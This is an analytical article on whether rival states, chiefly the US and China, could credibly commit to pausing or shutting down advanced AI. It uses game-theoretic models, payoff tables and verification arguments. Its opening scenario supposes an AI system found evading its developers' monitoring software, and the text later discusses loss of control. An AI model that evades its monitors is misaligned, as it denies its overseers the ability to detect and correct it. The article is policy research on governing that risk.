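# Credibility of mutual shutdown commitments between rival states developing advanced AI

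## What states would promise and what makes a promise credible

A mutual shutdown commitment is a promise by each of two rival states to stop developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or to switch off existing systems, provided the other does the same. Writers usually have the United States and China in mind, since their companies build the most capable systems. Nobody can force either government to keep such a promise, so most researchers study when one state would have good reason to believe the other.

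Suppose a state's engineers find that its most capable AI system has been evading its monitoring software. They fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Intelligence reports suggest that a rival state runs a similarly capable system, built by similar methods, that may well have the same fault. If the government shuts down only its own system, the danger from the rival's system remains, and the rival keeps any military and economic advantage that system provides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that, for some risks, restraint by one side can put that side at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. The government could offer to shut down its system if the rival does the same, but it must first decide exactly what it is offering.

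### Four promises and how easily a state could reverse them

The promise that fits this case most directly is to withdraw the running system. A trained model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights, and to run it an operator loads copies of the file onto chips in data centres. Switching the system off ends the running copies and leaves the file. The state loses the use of the system at once, which makes this a costly promise to keep. Yet an operator who still has the file, the chips and the staff could probably have the system running again within hours or days. (How an outsider could check that a system is off is a separate and difficult problem.)

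Destroying the stored model goes further, because once the last copy is gone, the state has to train a replacement. For a leading system, that means running thousands of chips for months. But files are easy to copy, and a rival's inspectors can watch an operator erase one copy without learning whether another exists elsewhere. The state would also still have the training data, the code and the people who wrote it. The replacement may well cost less than the original, because better algorithms and data keep raising the capability that a given amount of computation can produce. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that would make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what its rivals fear. Deletion would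 come close to being such a guarantee only if the state had also given up the means to train another model.

A promise to stop training stronger systems, commonly called a pause, leaves existing systems running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a detailed version for a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. It also restricts research, since better algorithms could make systems more capable without larger training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adopts the same draft and treats chip controls and research restrictions as its two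 main parts. Scher and colleagues want both countries to take part because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

A government can end a training pause by giving an order, but it gains a stronger system only when a new training run finishes. Ending a pause therefore takes longer to have an effect than restarting a finished model. The larger problem for a government with an unsafe system is that a pause does not cover that system. The draft preserves access to current AI applications on the assumption that they are safe, which in this case has turned out to be wrong.

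Slowing down is the vaguest promise of the four. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as favouring "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". Such a promise means little until the parties agree on how fast they would otherwise have gone. A state can also break it gradually, moving staff and chips to a faster programme without any single act that a rival could cite as a breach.

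A promise that is easy to reverse, such as switching a system off, gives the rival little reassurance, but it lets the state that made it switch the system back on if the rival cheats. A promise to delete the model reassures the rival most, but it is also the most dangerous promise to make first, because a government that has destroyed its model has no quick reply if it then learns that the rival secretly kept one.

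In early December 2026, the United States and China had no agreement in force to pause or shut down AI. They had agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, Wu reported in September (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). According to the US Treasury secretary, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

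### No court above the parties

If two companies made such an agreement and one broke it, the other could sue, and a court could seize the violator's assets if it refused to pay. No court has that power over great powers. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only where they have consented to its jurisdiction. The United Nations Security Council can act on the court's judgments, but the United States and China can each veto such action. When the court ruled against the United States in 1986 over its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea.

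*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the general argument to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held in 1978 that states can fail to cooperate even when all of them prefer peace, because without an authority above them they struggle to make credible commitments. States still keep many agreements when doing so serves their interests, others would find out about a breach, and a breach would bring consequences they want to avoid. A shutdown commitment would have to depend on the same conditions.

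Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do, or not to do, something in the future, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the maker will uphold. They also use a game-theoretic test from the economist Reinhard Selten, under which adversaries have grounds for that belief only if upholding the commitment would be rational when the maker has to act on it. A president may sign an agreement sincerely but find it rational to cheat two years later, in which case the promise was never credible under Selten's test. The test also applies to threats. "We will resume training if you do" is credible only if the state would want to resume once the rival had cheated. Patell and Guest acknowledge that in practice governments may believe a promise that fails the test.

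On their account, a state can make a commitment credible in two ways. It can communicate what it wants in a way the rival will believe, or it can change its own future choices so that it would have no incentive, or no ability, to break its word. Which one it needs depends on why the rival doubts it, and simple game-theoretic models are good at separating the possible reasons.

### Two games that look alike

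In the simplest game, each of two states chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain its AI programme or race. Each state assigns a number, its payoff, to each of the four possible outcomes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, uses the standard names for these payoffs. A state receives the reward (R) if both restrain and the punishment (P) if both race. If only one races, it receives the temptation payoff (T) and the other receives the sucker's payoff (S).

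An equilibrium is a set of choices from which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) caution in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that an equilibrium identifies a stable outcome but does not predict what the rival will do.

To see where such payoffs might come from, one can put illustrative numbers into a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that exactly one of two countries will be first to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for people on most economic and military tasks. Let being first be worth 10 and being second 2. Two states that move at the same speed have equal chances, so each can expect 6. If only one races, let its chance of being first rise to 75 per cent, which gives it an expected 8 and leaves the other with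 4. Racing by either state also imposes a cost on both, because haste raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. (The restrained option in this model is slower and more careful development, not a complete halt, but a halt can produce the same ordering of payoffs.)

In the first case, the shared loss is small, say 1, and it reduces both states' payoffs whenever at least one of them races. Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

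| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| A races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each 5, although mutual restraint would give each 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S. A promise of restraint cannot be credible here unless something changes the payoffs. Better information alone is not enough, because a state that knew its rival would comply would still do better by cheating.

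Now let the shared cost of racing be 4 and leave everything else as it was.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice, getting 6 rather than 4 if B restrains and 2 rather than 0 if B races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. This is an assurance game, with R > T > P > S, also called a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

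The difficulty in an assurance game is that each state must be confident enough that the other will restrain. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability q. A's expected payoff is then 6q from restraint and 4q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so restraint is better only if q is greater than one half. Other payoffs would change the threshold, but even a state that sincerely prefers mutual restraint will race if it doubts the other enough.

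Talking may not be enough for the two governments to clear up this doubt. In the second table, a state that has already decided to race gets 4 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races. It too wants its rival to hold back, so it will promise restraint as readily as an honest state would, and the listener learns rather little from the promise.

### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and breakout

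The state could learn more from evidence. Monitoring means collecting information about a rival's conduct, such as how much electricity a data centre draws. Verification means judging from that information whether the rival is complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In the second table, a state's confidence only has to exceed one half.

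Enforcement means responding when the rival does not comply. The parties have to do this themselves because there is no authority above them. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the offending project.

Any of the three can fail while the others work. Accurate power readings may not show whether the chips are running an old system or training a new one. A state may be sure of a violation but do nothing because responding would hurt it too much. Sometimes no direct proof emerges because the suspected party refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a breach. They note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors' governments can presume that a party refusing to cooperate has also committed a substantive violation.

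The violation that governments would fear most is breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly resumes AI development while the other still complies. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty seemed fanciful because breakout would be too easy and a state a few months behind might never catch up. Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for expecting breakout: the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on that incentive. Good verification could be nearly sufficient for a state that is merely afraid, as in the second table, but a state with the incentive, as in the first, would want to cheat even under perfect inspection. The post goes further and holds that in a stag hunt a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure of the other. That is right for a single choice with fixed payoffs, but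 the claim doesn't cover a state whose payoffs change after it has stopped.

What the states have promised also affects how easily one of them could break out. If they have switched their systems off but kept the files, a state can cheat just by loading a file. If they have destroyed their models and stopped training, a cheating state needs months of work on a large number of chips, which gives the other side months longer to notice.

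Before the government with the unsafe system relies on its rival's word, it needs answers to the following questions:

1. Does each state gain from stopping if the other stops?
2. Will it still gain when the choice comes round again, perhaps after the balance of power has shifted?
3. Can each government hold to the promise against pressure from its own companies and politicians?
4. What can each state find out about the abilities and faults of the other's AI systems?
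5. Can inspectors see enough to reassure one state without exposing the other to theft or attack?
6. By what means could they establish that training has stopped or that a system is off?
7. Would they discover a breakout before the cheat had gained a lasting advantage?
8. What would the cheat then lose, and what does a state receive for complying?

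## When each state gains from stopping if the other stops

If a state would gain by racing even after its rival had stopped, its promise to stop is not credible. Whether it would gain depends on how much it expects from winning, how bad a shared catastrophe would be, and how much racing changes the chance of each. Since 2013, researchers have combined these quantities in several small models. They reach different conclusions, partly because they define stopping differently. In some models, stopping means that both states keep building AI but more carefully, while in others it means that neither builds it at all.

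### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

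In the simplest version, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, except that it lies between 0 and some maximum, μ. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning where a rival would otherwise have won is worth s × e to it. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which for n teams is one case in n. The gain and the loss balance at the equilibrium, s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

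With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety. If three more teams join at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. (In other versions, where teams know more about each other's progress, the danger can be greater still.)

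No team in this model wants a disaster. The risk comes entirely from each team's wish not to be beaten, which is why later writers on AI races keep returning to the model. But the teams can only choose how careful to be, and one of them always builds the AI, so the model cannot show whether a promise not to build would hold. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Some opponents of an AI treaty think national leaders are close to that position.

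### When the shared cost outweighs the gain from racing

The two payoff tables in the previous section are numerical examples of the model by Abraham and colleagues. In the general model, A is the payoff for being first, B is the smaller payoff for being second, x is the cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating one (less than one half), and c is the shared cost of acceleration.

Two cautious countries each expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second gives its gain from breaking ranks:

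(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, a state gains by accelerating even when its rival is cautious, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, the game is an assurance game.

If the payoffs remain 10 and 2 but the cautious country's chance against an accelerating rival rises from 25 to 30 per cent, mutual caution still gives each country 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 7.6 before subtracting the shared cost, so the threshold is 1.6. With a shared cost of 1, it ends up with 6.6 and is better off than under mutual caution, but with a cost of 3 it gets only 4.6 and is worse off.

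If the rival is already accelerating, a cautious country expects 4.4 − c and an accelerating one expects 6 − c. Accelerating is better by 1.6 whatever the value of c, because one accelerating country is enough to impose all of c on both. Greater danger can therefore make mutual caution stable, but it doesn't give a country a reason to stay cautious while its rival accelerates, so a mutual race remains an equilibrium of the assurance game.

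The greater the danger, the less each country has to trust the other. In this model, caution is the better choice when the probability that the rival will also be cautious exceeds the racing gain divided by the shared cost c, which is 1.6/c in the example. With a cost of 3, a country must think its rival at least 53 per cent likely to hold back. With a cost of 16, 10 per cent is enough. With a cost of 1.7, just above the 1.6 needed for an assurance game, it must be 94 per cent sure, so an assurance game this close to the threshold may be hardly any easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

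These results lean on some strong simplifications, and Abraham and colleagues list many of them. The countries are equally capable and agree about the risks. One of them is certain to succeed in the end. A second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger that the first has created; if it did add something, c would no longer drop out, and a country might have reason to hold back even from a race in progress. (They also build a repeated version, in which returns from ordinary AI progress matter as well.)

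A later model, also from RAND, starts from a harsher set of choices (Root, 2026, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*). In its one-round version, the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. New weapons and the option of striking first worsen the situation. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control, so here too cooperation depends on a danger that both states share.

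### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The cost c bundles together how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* separates the two. The post concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, and it assumes that if both states stop, nobody builds it and nothing changes. That outcome is worth 0. Let a successful builder gain W, let a catastrophe cost everyone D, and let p be the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. A state that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. This is zero when

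p = W/(W + D)

and negative when p is any higher. If a catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good, building alone stops paying once the risk passes 50 per cent. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent.

Unlike the RAND model, this formula does not include how much a state would lose if its rival won. If coming second were worth −10 instead of 2, the RAND threshold in the example would rise from 1.6 to 4. Two cautious countries in the RAND model are still competing, and one of them will come second, so each always has a reason to speed up. When both have stopped altogether, neither is about to lose. By this reasoning, a complete halt is easier to sustain than a promise to race carefully, as long as both states expect the halt to last.

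Much depends on the ratio of D to W. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that winning could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner would shape the whole future. The commenter added that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that government leaders do not take life extension into account. The commenter expected them to start doing so at about the time they start taking extinction seriously. If the commenter is right, a leader could believe everything researchers say about the danger and still want to build superintelligence.

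Neither state wants an agreement if the risk is very small and the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing. Each would then rather have both states race than have both stop.

### When the leader pauses and the follower races

Roussel and colleagues drop the assumption that the two states are level. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth.
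- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is a multiple of the value of a safe win. A cost of 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good.
- Technological uncertainty covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more of it there is, the less a lead in capability guarantees victory.

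Each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if a paused state wins there is none. The 15 per cent is a judgement informed by surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome about as bad as that or worse at 10 per cent or more. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain.

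Suppose two states are equally matched, the winner's advantage is 1 and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent but accepts the risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth that risk if the cost of losing control is below 1.59. Above 1.59, a state would rather pause if its rival pauses. It would pause while its rival raced only if the cost were above 8.86.

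These switching points produce four possible outcomes. The table gives the range of costs for each, first when the states are level and then when one leads by 0.2. That leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states behaved alike.

| Outcome | What the states do | Cost range, level states | Cost range, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
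| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

Subversion occurs because the two states lose different amounts from the same pause. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, but it is still the favourite and its victory would be safe. The follower's chance rises from 12 to 38 per cent, which tempts it to accept a risk that the leader will not. By Selten's test, which Patell and Guest use, the leader's promise to pause is credible because it would pause anyway. Its threat to resume if the follower cheats is not credible, because the leader would still do better by staying paused after the follower had cheated.

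Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first switching point for level states from 1.59 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect and also lowers the upper point from 8.86 to about 2.2. Cutting the assumed risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the first switching point to about 2.9, even though it also makes racing less of an advantage in this model. A government that thinks racing is a little safer than Roussel and colleagues assume may therefore be in a different game.

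When both states pause in the scenario Roussel and colleagues describe, one of them still goes on to win, safely. This "pause" is therefore closer to mutual caution than to a shutdown, and fear of coming second still affects each state's decision.

### Stopping without the means to retaliate

Hunter Ash, quoted at length in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks people who compare AI agreements with nuclear arms control miss a basic difference. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its rival holds fire because it is certain to be fired upon in return. But those who worry about superintelligent AI believe that "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that honours an agreement has nothing to fire back with, so it loses if its rival builds a superintelligence in secret and keeps control of it. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the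 chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

Ash is right about retaliation, but a builder in these models holds back because its own system might escape its control. The 50 per cent figure follows only if losing control would be no worse than winning would be good. The post also points out that the assurance game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, no matter how terrible it would be to be badly beaten.

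That reply is correct but incomplete, because the more a state fears defeat, the surer it must be that its rival will stop, so Ash's worry still matters. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A state certain that its rival would stop would stop too, since building alone is worth −1 to it, so this remains an assurance game however bad defeat is. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, the state should stop when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop. If defeat is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

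The honest state might also have other means of retaliating. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not fully impose its will on a rival capable of a devastating nuclear strike in response. Losing the AI race would then be much less bad than being conquered. This depends largely on whether advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or block their launch.

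According to a bleaker commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Washington and Beijing both understand the danger of advanced AI but are more afraid of the other building it first. On this view, each ignores the risk of disaster when it decides whether to race, because a disaster would harm everyone while the benefits of winning would go to one country.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) formalizes this argument. Investors facing an irreversible and uncertain decision usually do well to wait, and waiting is worth more when a mistake would be worse. In Tan's model, waiting does not protect a state, because it suffers the same catastrophe if its rival deploys a faulty system first. The expected loss is therefore the same whether the state deploys now or lets the rival go first, so it does not affect the choice between them. Tan calls the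 result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which both states deploy although each expects to be worse off than if neither had. A larger catastrophe widens the region, because it makes deployment more harmful without making either state delay. Tan also predicts that smaller accidents would not slow the race.

Tan's result rests on largely the same arithmetic as the assurance game, though it appears to contradict it. In the RAND example, a state facing an accelerating rival did better by 1.6 if it raced too, whatever the shared cost. Tan observes that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race starts, whereas Tan's players take the opponent's acceleration as given. Tan's result therefore explains well why a state keeps going when it expects its rival to keep going. It gives no reason to think the state would continue if it could see that its rival had stopped, which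 is the situation a mutual commitment tries to create.

The cancellation also requires that a second state racing adds no danger. That seems doubtful, since a government with a rival close behind has less time for testing. And a state that holds back may still finish first with a safer system. This is why evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model pause even against a racing rival once the harm from losing control exceeds 8.86.

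Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further towards the pessimists and assume that states care above all about their own survival, so that a rival's decisive advantage is as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as fatal whether or not China can control it, so it builds because that risk is larger. If it put the chance of China building at 5 per cent instead, it would be safer not to build, even though it still regarded defeat as no better than extinction.

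Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back.

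The payoff of only 2 for racing alone carries most of the weight. Katzke and Futerman defend it with three dangers that a lone racer would face:

- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack the project before it is finished. Secrecy offers no easy way out, because if spies can get in the rival keeps pace, and if they cannot it has more reason to use force.
- An AI able to overpower national militaries would probably have improved very fast, which leaves little time to learn how to control it.
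- The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions too.

All three follow from the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which is also the usual reason for racing. The argument is strong for people who hold that belief and weaker for a government that expects AI to bring large but gradual gains. It also assumes that states want security, since a government that wanted to dominate its rival would value racing alone at well above 2.

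### How much winning would be worth

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the decisive advantage itself. They start with payoffs an advocate of racing might accept, then revise them in two steps.

| | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of racing's advocates | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
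| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision makes a mutual race worse, but the states still face a prisoner's dilemma. The second reduces the reward for racing alone, and several arguments support it. If AI improves step by step, a state one step behind may be nearly as strong as the leader, and only a very large lead would be decisive. Large leads are hard to keep. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that AI companies could not stop a capable state from stealing their models, and a rival that could not catch up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Very rapid self-improvement could create a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the resulting AI, in which case the leading state would gain no advantage from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard these arguments as conclusive, because AI may, for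 example, help companies secure their systems.

The last row is less reassuring than it seems, because a state that is certain its rival will stop gets 3 whether it races or stops, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it has any doubt, racing is better, because it gets 1 instead of 0 when the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the ranking of the payoffs more than the numbers, but the tie is part of the ranking. For an agreement to be stable, racing alone has to be worth clearly less than mutual restraint. Agreed penalties could achieve this, as could a higher estimate of the danger to the lone racer. Grace (2026) makes a similar point about the danger in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that speed is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

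Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, and they consider such certainty unrealistic. In their view, the United States and China were not yet in a race in mid-2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A government that raced because it thought its rival was certain to do so could cause the race it feared. Their evidence dates from 2025 and would be weaker if either government had since started racing in earnest.

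### What leaders would have to believe

Nobody knows the true value of c or p, so each government chooses by its own estimate. Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and that cooperation becomes possible if both judge the reverse.

Roussel and colleagues argue that estimates of the danger are rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in Britain later that year. In a 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. This is fair evidence of concern among researchers and voters, but weaker evidence about governments. President Trump revoked one of the paper's examples, President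 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. That would make the race an assurance game for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. But governments would make the shutdown commitment, not company heads. For China, the post cites a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control, though its author is unsure how to interpret it.

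A leader's opinion of AI in general may matter less than their opinion of the country's own project, because the W/(W + D) threshold applies to the system that the state itself would build. A president could think the rival's engineers would very likely lose control and still gain by building alone, if they completely trusted the country's own engineers. A government whose engineers have caught their own system evading its monitors has lost that trust, so it is a more believable partner than one that has only read about the danger.

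Both states must also be worried enough about the shared cost. Suppose, in the RAND example, where the threshold is 1.6, that one country puts the shared cost at 3 and the other at 1. The first would hold back if its rival did. The second accelerates because it gains by doing so whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it accelerates too.

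## How repeated choices and shifts in power affect the promise

In most of the models above, each state chooses once. A government that had halted its AI programme would have to decide again every month whether to keep it halted, with new intelligence about its rival and perhaps a different balance of power. Repetition can make its promise more credible, because the rival may retaliate later if it cheats now. But this deters cheating only if the rival would still be able to retaliate, and a state that expects to be much stronger next year may not fear retaliation.

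### How retaliation can sustain a promise

Suppose the two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year instead of once. Mutual restraint gives each of them 6 a year, a lone racer gets 7, and a mutual race gives each 5. Each state promises to hold back until the other races, and to race forever after. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values a payoff one year away at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, its later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the gain of 1 whenever δ is above one half. A reasonably patient government will therefore keep its word, even though each year on its own is still a prisoner's dilemma.

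Abraham and colleagues draw on the general form of this result, the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat in it. Cheating in the round before then puts no future cooperation at risk, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

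Retaliation also fails if the victim is no longer there to carry it out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Repetition does not help them, however long they expect to live in the same town, because the one who trusts first may be dead. In the numerical example, suppose a year of cheating has a 25 per cent chance of knocking the rival out for good, after which the cheat gets 7 a year for ever. Restraint then requires a δ of at least two thirds. If the chance of a knockout is 50 per cent or more, no amount of patience is enough.

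Fearon sees much less difficulty in an assurance game. He finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to settle on the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. That is fair if each knows that the other prefers mutual restraint. Cooperation is harder in the case described earlier, where a state cannot tell whether its rival prefers mutual restraint or is only pretending to.

### A race that could end in any round

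Nobody can know in advance when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and its arrival would end the repeated game between rival states. Abraham and colleagues model this as a game in which two countries choose between cautious and accelerated development in every round. With probability p, neither reaches AGI in that round and play continues. Otherwise one of them does, the game ends, and both receive the payoffs of the one-round model. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each earns C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone earns F, and its cautious rival earns E.

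In the simplest version, each country picks one policy and keeps to it until AGI arrives. On average they collect interim returns p/(1 − p) times, which is nine times when p is 0.9 and once when p is 0.5. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

The last bracket is the gain from defecting in the one-round game. It equals 0.6 when A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.3 and the shared cost c is 1. The table shows how much higher the payoff from caution must be in each round than the payoff from accelerating alone, both when c is 1 and when it is higher.

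| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Required C − F, shared cost of 1 | Required C − F, shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | −12.6 |

With a shared cost of 1, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint lasts only if caution is more profitable than acceleration before AGI arrives. The advantage can be very small when AGI is remote, but it must be large when AGI is likely to arrive in the next round or two. Even a small advantage may be hard to find, since a country that accelerates would normally expect better products sooner. Caution could still be more profitable if acceleration led to accidents or very expensive crash programmes.

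Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, but the right-hand column shows that this depends on the shared cost. When that cost is high enough to make the one-round game an assurance game, the required difference is negative, so restraint can survive even if accelerating brings a somewhat higher payoff in the meantime. In that case, restraint also becomes more robust as AGI approaches, because the catastrophe that deters each country is closer too.

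The model keeps p, the chance of reaching AGI, constant whatever the countries do. Abraham and colleagues note that in practice it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, an agreement that was stable at first in the prisoner's dilemma could fail later, and states that expected this would have less reason to keep it now. A complete halt would have the opposite effect, since nobody would reach AGI while both states complied.

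### Permanent retaliation after one breach

Neither country can react to the other in that version. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a strategy called the grim trigger, in which both countries are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Their condition for restraint can be rearranged as

(p/(1 − p))(C − D) + c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a state loses by cheating. The state forgoes the better interim returns of mutual caution for the rest of the game and ensures that AGI will arrive at the shared cost c. The right side is what the state gains from its head start in the round when it cheats: a better chance of being first if AGI arrives in that round, and a better interim return if it doesn't.

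Suppose the shared cost is still 1, and the interim returns are 1 for mutual caution, 1.2 for accelerating alone and 0.8 for mutual acceleration. Accelerating alone has a higher return than mutual caution, so restraint would fail at every value of p if the countries could not retaliate. With the grim trigger, a country that cheats gives up 2.8 and gains about 0.5 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, it gives up only 1.2 and gains 1.0. Restraint fails once p falls below about 0.39, because the game is then too likely to end before retaliation has reduced the cheating country's returns by much.

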